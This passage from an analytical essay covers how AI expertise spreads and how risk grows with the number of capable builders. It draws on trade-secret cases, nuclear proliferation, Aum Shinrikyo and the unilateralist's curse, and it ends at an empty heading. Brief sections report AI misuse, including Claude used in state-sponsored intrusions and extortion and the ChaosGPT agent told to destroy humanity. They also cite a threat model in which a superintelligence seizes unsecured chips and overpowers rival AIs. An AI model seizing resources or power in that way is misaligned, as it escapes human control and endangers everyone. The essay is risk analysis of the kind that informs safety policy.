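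Employees can take documents that explain how a system works. The best-known case is Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During that time, a Chinese startup tried to recruit him as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document quoted in the indictment said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

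In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended his theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence for this insufficient and threw out all seven espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

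The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. The department, not a court, concluded that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry denies that the country's progress in AI has anything to do with stolen secrets.

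The court found that Ding took the files, but not that anyone built a supercomputer with them. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them" and never transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". To build a supercomputer, whoever held the files would still have needed thousands of chips, as well as engineers who could adapt Google's designs to them.

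The case of Xuechen Li, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, has established much less. xAI sued Li in August 2025, accusing him of taking its trade secrets, and sued OpenAI the following month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in June 2026, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI had induced Li to take anything, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. She had dismissed an earlier version in February, and xAI can't file the claim again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Her ruling did not decide whether Li had taken secrets, so that remains an allegation.

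In an older case, Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

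These cases may not be typical, since courts hear only about thefts that an employer has noticed and can prove. Unlike copied files, knowledge that an employee carries in memory leaves no trace. Zhisuan advertised its "experience" with Google's platform, and Ding could have offered investors some of that experience legally if he had resigned and taken no documents.

### Secrecy and non-compete terms

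Companies can limit how much know-how departing employees take to competitors by telling each employee less. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun restricting information about new projects to approved staff. While o1 was in development, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Such restrictions also protect against theft and gossip.

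Secrecy between teams also slows the company's own work. A researcher who can't see another team's results may repeat a failed experiment or miss a useful connection between two projects. The people who know most about a frontier system, such as the leaders of large training runs, have to see many parts of it, and they are also the people competitors most want to hire. A small group has an advantage because it can share everything internally while trusting only fifty people.

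A non-compete agreement stops an employee from joining a competitor for a fixed time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce almost all of them. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them for some staff in Britain, lasting up to a year in some cases. Over a year, much of what a researcher knows about current experiments can go out of date, though their research taste will still be useful.

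In 1985 Michigan began enforcing noncompete agreements, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than they otherwise would have. In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that enforcement also drove inventors to states that did not enforce the agreements, especially inventors whose work had the most influence. A government that restricts job changes may therefore keep more know-how inside its existing companies but lose some of its best people to other places.

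### Export rules, visas and travel limits

American export law also covers technology shared in conversation. If an employer in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country (a "deemed export"), and the employer may need a licence. The rule has large exceptions for published information and basic research, and it doesn't apply to permanent residents. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before he started copying files, so the rule would not have prevented Google from giving him access to its systems.

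The rule also works best for technologies that officials can list precisely, such as chipmaking equipment. Useful advice about training a language model may be one sentence long and consist mostly of general knowledge. Requiring a licence for each conversation that includes such advice would halt research in any company with many foreign employees, and a malicious employee would ignore the requirement.

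Visa policy affects who gets the chance to learn these skills. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on many new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. The fee is less than a third of what Epoch AI says a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns in a year. A frontier developer can easily pay that, but a university or a startup with $10 million may not be able to. The fee probably affects small groups more than the large companies whose secrets the government most wants to protect.

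China has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some of its AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports describe official advice and company practice, not a published law, and outsiders can't tell how many people are affected.

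Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese researchers or talk to them at conferences, and harder for those researchers to learn from others. But they don't restrict publication, and a foreign engineer can learn far more from DeepSeek's papers and weights than from a short conversation with one of its employees.

### Whether restrictions send talent to rivals

Critics of visa restrictions argue that a researcher whom the United States turns away will work for a competitor instead. The most widely used data come from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers whose papers were accepted at the NeurIPS conference. It treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field and assigns each a country of origin based on where they earned their first degree.

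| Leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |

Fewer of these researchers worked in the United States in 2022, but the table can't show that restrictions were the reason. Chinese universities were training many more AI researchers, Chinese companies had more jobs for them, and the pandemic had made travel difficult. The data also miss people at frontier developers who no longer publish, so they probably understate the American share.

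Chinese researchers who reach the United States mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that higher pay is part of the reason. Staying in China is also a real option, since more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left the country to study or work.

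Suppose the United States refuses to admit 100 such researchers who would have behaved like Carnegie's group. The refusal prevents at most 13 of them from taking American experience to a rival. It also leaves the other 87 abroad, where they can work for that rival from the start, though without experience at an American company. The restriction makes sense if 13 people with frontier experience are worth more to the rival than 87 able people without it. DeepSeek's success with young, locally trained staff suggests that they aren't, at least for a company with enough chips to learn by doing.

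Forcing out people who already have the experience is harder to defend, because the rival then gains both the researcher and the know-how. The United States did this with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Officials revoked his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and kept him from leaving until 1955. He then returned to China and led its missile programme.

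Refusing visas to skilled workers does not always help a rival government or company. Britta Glennon, an economist, found that multinational firms responded to limits on H-1B visas by hiring more people at their own offices abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China, so the same employers kept control of the work. Border controls also do nothing to slow the spread of know-how when researchers form a new group without leaving California, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI.

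## Whether hostile groups could gather the people they need

Governments use visa and export rules to keep skilled people and their know-how from hostile states and groups. These rules matter most if such states and groups would otherwise struggle to find them. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran an experiment to see how few people a country would need to design an atomic bomb.

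### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts at the time used "Nth country" to mean whichever country would get nuclear weapons next. In 1964 the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished physics doctorates, to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The aim, as quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design.

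The three could use the laboratory's computers but not classified material. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed that an idea was right. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that they finished after three person-years, spread over about two and a half years. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who oversaw the project, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

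Frank later suggested that not just any three physicists could have done this. The laboratory had picked people who had already shown that they could do independent research, and all three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. That is a high standard, but hundreds of new graduates met it every year. The three also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published physics, advantages that the Manhattan Project's scientists had lacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few able people can work out for themselves something that others have already done, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have done it first.

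Nobody built or tested the bomb, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, workshops and a supply of nuclear material. The report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost $60 million to build, roughly $600 million in today's money, and $10 million a year to run. It would need a staff of several hundred, about a hundred times as many people as the three who designed the weapon. Selden later said that a terrorist group might manage to build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

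A group that has recruited the right people still has to get them to work on what it wants. The physicists knew of a simpler design that they could have finished much sooner, but they chose the harder problem because they found it more interesting and thought it had more potential. Two reviewers at the laboratory pointed out that a country's leaders might have preferred quick results.

### When the plans were not enough

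Livermore's own early history shows what the experiment left out. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all the documents at Los Alamos, where an earlier team had built the first atomic bombs, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, blames the failures partly on the designers' choice of unfamiliar designs and partly on their inexperience. He adds that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. At the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 people that skilled.

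*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes from such cases that nuclear weapons would, in an important sense, be uninvented if everyone stopped designing them and the last designers died without training successors. Papers and blueprints would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to redo much of the original work.

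Countries that obtained blueprints still had to redo much of the work. Soviet spies supplied detailed information about the first American bombs, but the Soviet Union still took four years to build the industry it needed, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and some nuclear material from China in 1982, but Dennis thinks this hardly sped up its programme. Engineers in Iran lost equipment and probably weeks of work because they didn't know one simple assembly precaution, according to Alisa Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007).

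All three countries solved these problems through trial and error. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but rarely stops it. This conclusion is compatible with the Nth Country Experiment, which ended before the work that depends most on practical skill. It also means that the need for tacit knowledge protects best against groups with little time or money.

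The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan showed how much the buyer's organisation matters. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took designs home, and Pakistan gave him a laboratory, a large staff and years to make them work. He later sold equipment and plans to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in several countries.

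Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis finds it "entirely unclear" who in Libya could have used it, and compares it to the advanced Western arms that Libya had bought but nobody in its forces could operate. Libya would also have depended on Khan for every skill it lacked, and could not have told whether he was selling it faulty parts. It gave up the programme in December 2003, with much of the equipment still in crates. Khan's knowledge was far more useful to a state that could put hundreds of engineers to work on it than to one that expected to buy a finished product.

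### Soviet scientists after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. American officials feared that many would sell their skills to hostile governments or terrorists, but Carrigan notes that the mass exodus they expected never happened. Many scientists emigrated to Western countries instead. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) writes that few weapons scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to seek money as traders and handymen in Russian cities.

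There may have been exceptions. Dennis cites reports that Iran hired Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute. According to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), Danilenko denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme had left the former Soviet Union, and that no one knew how many had moved to countries of concern. It also describes Igor Domaradskij, a former director in that programme, who was desperate for work. By his own account, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 and to the president of a Russian region in 1993, but he reportedly got no reply.

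Carrigan thinks that officials misunderstood how countries get their experts. Governments that succeed in building nuclear weapons send their own scientists to study or work abroad, often in civilian nuclear energy, and then bring them home. They almost never recruit foreigners for important work. In the 1960s, for example, South Africa sent scientists to laboratories in the United States and Germany. While Western governments were paying Russian experts to stay in Russia, Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) call "brain drain through training".

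The United States started its best-known payment scheme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. The program was meant to pay weapons scientists for civilian research that would lead to permanent private-sector jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an evaluation by the auditors who work for Congress, found that many of the scientists the program paid did not claim to have any weapons experience. According to FEDweek, the Department of Energy included such people in the total of more than 16,770 scientists it said it had engaged. Digges (2008) reports that some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

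Officials at ten weapons institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so it may have strengthened some of the institutes it was supposed to draw people away from. According to Arnaudo, in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, some of the institutes were also helping Russia build a nuclear power station in Iran, which led American lawmakers to ask whether the US government was indirectly assisting Iran's nuclear programme. After the evaluation, the Energy Department had its intelligence office check scientists' backgrounds and began phasing out more than 50 lower-priority projects.

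The best evidence for paying scientists comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, reported in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005) and later in Ball and Gerber's journal article, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, though far fewer are known to have gone. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say they would consider it, but Russian grants made no difference. However, scientists who applied for Western money may have been friendlier to the West to begin with, and the department that ran the payment scheme also sponsored the research.

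Grants that the financier George Soros gave to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists provide a cleaner test. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ina Ganguli (2017) compared people who narrowly qualified with people who narrowly missed out, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. The grants more than doubled publications and made recipients more likely to stay in science. Modest sums can therefore keep scientists in civilian research during a crisis, but the study did not measure whether the grants kept anyone from working for a hostile government.

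Frontier AI researchers don't need such help now, because companies already pay them far more than most hostile groups could. The Soviet case would become more relevant if investors lost faith in AI and companies laid off thousands of specialists at once.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still fell far short of its aims. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on weapons that its leader, Shoko Asahara, hoped would bring about the end of the world. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had also spent years on biological weapons, which apparently harmed nobody.

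The cult's scientists had the wrong experience. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but had no practical training in the kind of work the cult attempted. Bleek thinks the project would probably have failed at several later stages even if it had got past the first. The cult also gave up a source of reliable materials by avoiding legitimate suppliers, for fear that the police would trace its purchases.

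The cult's leadership made matters worse. Asahara changed priorities on a whim. Members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for plans for an earthquake machine, and they bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, wrongly expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. Members had earlier killed a man who tried to leave, and scientists working for such people have little reason to report that a project is going badly.

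Much of this comes from interviews with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row, in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, blames the cult's failure as much on its bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. Effective policing did not cause the failure either. After neighbours complained, officers visited one of the cult's buildings and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

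### How far the comparison applies to AI

Libya hoped to buy a finished system from Khan rather than plans. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a finished system, without the risk that a supplier has left out a part. They still need chips to run it, but chips are much easier to get than nuclear material because companies sell them by the million and rent them out by the hour.

AI developers can acquire tacit knowledge faster too. Nuclear tests are rare, expensive and hard to hide, whereas an engineer can run a small training experiment every day without outsiders noticing. DeepSeek's young staff learned to build a competitive model in about a year and a half. Much of the skill also eventually gets built into tools. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that only a few technicians with "golden hands" could get to work until companies sold machines that did it. Free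 software has already reduced the skill needed to train models, and AI agents may reduce it further.

Frontier training is more like a weapons programme, because it takes thousands of advanced chips and specialists who can keep them working. Three clever graduates could learn from published papers how a language model works, just as Dobson and Selden learned how a bomb works. But they would still have to obtain the chips and specialists, and the Nth Country Experiment did not test that kind of step. If dangerous AI needed only ten such chips, as Byrnes expects it will, this obstacle would disappear and the experiment would be a much closer precedent.

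### States, criminals, terrorists and individuals

| Kind of actor | What it has | What it usually lacks | Best way to get AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich or large states | Money, universities, spies and loyal citizens | In some cases, enough advanced chips | Build its own and also use others' |
| Poor or isolated states | Control over their own experts | Legal access to chips | Adapt or steal an existing model |
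| Criminal groups | Money and technical staff | A commercial reason to do long research | Use an existing model |
| Terrorist groups | Committed members and sometimes money | Specialists, steady management and freedom to work openly | Use an open-weight model |
| Lone individuals | Nobody who might betray them | Money and labour | Use an existing model |

States have by far the best chance of building their own frontier model. Scientists don't need unusual motives to work for a state, since many able people consider it ordinary patriotism. Governments can also have their citizens learn abroad, as in the pattern Carrigan describes, and for AI an ordinary degree or job would be enough. Even isolated governments can find the money. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which would cover the compute for three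 frontier runs. But North Korea would still have to find someone willing to supply thousands of advanced chips or rent them out.

A state gains a lot from having its own model, because no foreign company can cut off its access or read what its spies ask. It still has reason to use someone else's model when that model is better or already suited to the task. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. China has capable models of its own, so the group evidently chose Claude even though it had alternatives.

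Criminal groups can hire skilled people. The Russian-speaking ransomware gang Conti had dozens of salaried employees and a recruitment department, according to internal messages leaked in 2022. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that Conti extorted at least $180 million in 2021, which is about a third of the compute cost of one frontier training run. Criminals also want quick profits, which they can make with existing models. WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised to criminals in 2023, reportedly used an open model from 2021. In August 2025, Anthropic said that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

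Terrorist groups would find it harder to build a model. Aum had enough money for small projects, but a group that has to hide cannot easily rent a large cluster for months, advertise for engineers or ask a supplier for help. Adapting a released model is more realistic. Aum could have afforded the extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, though DeepSeek's engineers had prepared for it with much larger experiments. A terrorist group might need only a few competent people to remove a model's safeguards or train it further on one subject.

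A lone individual has even less reason to start from scratch. Kembery cites a 2024 estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability falls a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029, but by then anyone would be able to download a much better model for free. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an attempt to cause harm using an existing model. In 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, someone set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on social media. It failed because the model was weak, so its failure is no reassurance about the much more capable agents available now.

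For most hostile groups, building their own AI would be better than using an existing one only in unusual circumstances. This could happen if, for example, companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models and became good at detecting misuse of closed ones, or if researchers published a cheap new method before anyone had released a model that uses it. Until something like that happens, most of these groups need a few people who can use and adapt AI rather than a team that can invent it.

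### Whether able people would join

A hostile group that wanted to build AI would have to recruit from a small pool. One recruiter estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people have developed and deployed a large model. If one in a thousand of them would knowingly help a terrorist group, that would be one or two people, who would have to reach the group before the police caught them. Among 200,000 people who could learn the work, the same rate would yield 200 recruits. The rate is invented, but the comparison shows why the spread of skills matters even if people become no more malicious.

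The number of people with bad intentions may not be what limits hostile groups. Hendrycks and colleagues say that psychopaths and sociopaths make up around 3% of the population, which would mean 60 in a pool of 2,000. But hardly any such people attempt mass murder, so the figure is a poor guide to recruitment. Frontier researchers can also earn large salaries, work with colleagues they respect and publish under their own names, and they would lose all of this by joining a terrorist group.

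Education by itself does not keep people out of violent groups. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists in the Muslim world. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with letter bombs, had been a mathematics professor at Berkeley. While Aum was still peaceful, it attracted a doctor and several scientists by offering them a purpose. Members moved towards murder one step at a time, and those who had taken part in one crime found it hard to leave before the next. A group that recruits this way doesn't need to find people who are already willing to kill.

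Some people help a hostile group without ever learning what their work is for. Aum's ordinary members worked in its weapons facilities, often apparently without knowing what the facilities were for, and some of Conti's programmers seem to have believed that they worked for a legitimate company. This kind of deception is easier in AI because, while a weapons designer can usually tell what the work is for, an engineer who makes training more efficient does the same job whether the model will be used to treat patients or to attack hospitals.

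An expert can also act alone from inside a legitimate institution. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could be tried, and a panel of the National Academies later judged that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, his employer had already supplied everything that Aum struggled to get. A malicious employee at a frontier developer would similarly have access to colleagues, chips and possibly model weights without having to recruit anybody.

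Able people rarely join terrorist groups, but this is a poor reason for confidence, because the same is not true of states and because a lack of recruits matters less as AI agents take over more of the work. It is most reassuring about the risk that a terrorist group could secretly assemble twenty frontier researchers, which no such group is known to have attempted.

### Builders who mean well

People who aren't hostile could also build or release something dangerous, believing that it would do good. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that releases a biological AI model because it could speed up medicine and save lives. If somebody then uses the model to create a weapon, the team can't undo the release. Even if most other teams would have thought the release too risky, the least cautious team can go ahead without their agreement.

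These builders have few of the problems that held Aum back. They can raise money openly, buy chips legally and advertise for staff. Investors have given neolabs billions of dollars, and a reckless company could raise similar sums if its plans looked promising. Able people will join, because the work is interesting and they see nothing wrong with it. Livermore's young physicists also picked the harder problem partly because it appealed to them.

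Some prominent researchers welcome the prospect of AI replacing humans, which most people would consider a catastrophe. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has said that AI may displace humans and that "we should not resist succession". Hendrycks and colleagues also report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called AIs humanity's rightful heirs. They discuss such views under malicious use, which seems unfair, since Sutton expects the change to be good and believing that AI will eventually replace people is different from planning to harm anyone. Still, a builder who holds this view has less reason to stop if a system starts to escape human control.

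Checks designed to catch criminals and terrorists would miss most well-meaning builders. A chip seller that investigated them would find a well-known scientist, a registered company and a plausible research plan. But these builders care about the law, their investors and their colleagues' opinions, so a government or funder can influence them in ways that would never work on Aum. To do so, it would have to recognise the danger before the builders did and persuade them to give up work they believed would save lives.

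## How risk changes as more groups become able

It takes only one careless builder to cause a disaster, so the danger depends on how many builders there are as well as on how careful each one is. Suppose that each of n groups causes a disaster with probability p, and that what happens to one group has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

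If each group has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, five groups together have about a 10% chance, and fifty have about a 64% chance. Thirty-five groups are enough to make a disaster more likely than not. If the 2% risk is per year, five groups working for ten years run as much risk as fifty groups working for one.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence. Even at the low end of that range, 10,000 groups with a 2% risk each would make a disaster practically certain. To keep the total risk below 10%, each group's risk would have to be under about one in 95,000. If government regulation made 9,900 of the groups perfectly safe, the other 100, still at 2% each, would together have an 87% chance of causing a disaster.

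### Shared mistakes

Real groups are not independent. They read the same papers, hire from one another and may use the same AI agents, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In every case in the table, a single group has a 2% risk, and only the source of that risk differs.

| Source of the risk | 1 group | 5 groups | 50 groups | 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group makes its own mistakes | 2% | 10% | 64% | Nearly 100% |
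| Half comes from a flaw that all groups share | 2% | 6% | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| There is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if so each group has a 20% chance of disaster | 2% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| All of it comes from a flaw that all groups share | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If groups make any mistakes of their own, a large enough number of groups will still make disaster nearly certain. The total risk stops rising only if there is a real chance that the technology is harmless whoever builds it. People who disagree about how much the number of groups matters may therefore be disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous at all. But if the groups instead share every flaw, none of them will have a reliable AI system that could help if a disaster does happen.

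### When the first group can stop the rest

If the first group to succeed can stop everyone else from trying, the total risk is only the first group's 2%. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to be able to do this, whether or not it does. He argues that a much more capable AI would find ways to gain power that earlier systems had missed, such as taking over chips that nobody had yet hacked or secured. He thinks it could overpower or outbid all the weaker AIs, even if they had been spreading around the world for five years.

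He calls this a "terrifying single point of failure", partly because he expects such an AI to have dangerous aims unless researchers make a breakthrough in controlling it. But he also acknowledges that a world with many powerful AIs might be unable to agree on limits to destructive technologies, and he doesn't say which risk is worse.

If a group could stop others but chose not to, one participant in the online discussion *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* expects that the number of AIs able to improve themselves would keep growing, in which case the original formula would apply again. The discussion also distinguishes between controlling the world forever and preventing any other AI from taking control for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. The risk also depends on how quickly the first group acts. If it needs a year to stop its rivals and twenty of them succeed in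 that year, there are 21 chances of disaster, and the total risk is about 35%. A group that could stop everyone would also hold the kind of concentrated power that makes coups possible.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far, p has stood for any kind of failure. One kind becomes more likely as the number of groups grows, even if every group is sensible and means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a project that any one of several actors could carry out alone. Each actor wants to go ahead only if the project would benefit everyone, but each judges its value with some error. Whether the project happens therefore depends on the most optimistic judgement.

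Suppose the project's true value is −1, so it would do harm, and each actor's estimate is off by a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. That happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is:

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%

With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is almost exactly 50%, and with fifty it is over 99.9%. A worse project is less likely to go ahead, since fewer people would mistake it for a good one, but with enough actors the chance is still substantial. If the true value were −4, a single actor would go ahead only once in about 32,000 cases, but among 10,000 actors, at least one would do so 27% of the time.

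Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and the actors' estimates are correct on average. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a less clear case. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make a bomb possible, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

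The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If five countries each had a veto over a treaty with a true value of +1, and judged it in the same way, at least one would wrongly reject it 58% of the time. An agreement to limit AI would have this problem if it needed every major country's consent.

### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But some evidence is dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

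Actors who can't communicate can instead require a higher estimate of a project's value before going ahead. Each asks what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it less favourably. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when projects vary as widely in value as the actors' errors do, two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. When four actors follow this rule, the chance that at least one of them carries out a project worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, while the chance for a project worth +1 is still about 94%. The rule is hard to apply, though, because actors have to guess how many others are in the same position and how wrong everyone's judgements tend to be.

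Actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a group. In the example with five actors and a project worth −1, a majority vote approves the project only 3% of the time. Something like this happened in 1974, when American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They waited until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

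It is less obvious who should vote on AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never learned how because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among AI developers would exclude researchers who quit because they thought the work was too dangerous. Following national law may not be enough either, because the most permissive country would then decide for everyone.

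### Whether the curse is really a problem

Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse did some good.

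*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress in every field, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to its specific harms. But these examples fit the model badly because, as one commenter observes, the model assumes that everyone is aiming at the common good, and the people Ellsberg defied had often taken part in what the papers exposed. AI companies don't fit the model perfectly either, because they expect to profit, but this probably worsens the problem by making them more eager to go ahead than impartial judges would be.

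Another objection is that society already catches most of these errors. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. He thinks the curse matters mainly where these safeguards are missing, as with small chances of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thinks future AI fits all three cases.

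Armstrong also thinks that small companies have less reason to worry about the curse than giants such as Google, because regulators can more easily withdraw a small company's product. This is a good reason to worry less about small groups if their AI can be withdrawn, but it doesn't apply to released model weights or to a superintelligence that a small group has lost control of.

### How racing changes the risk

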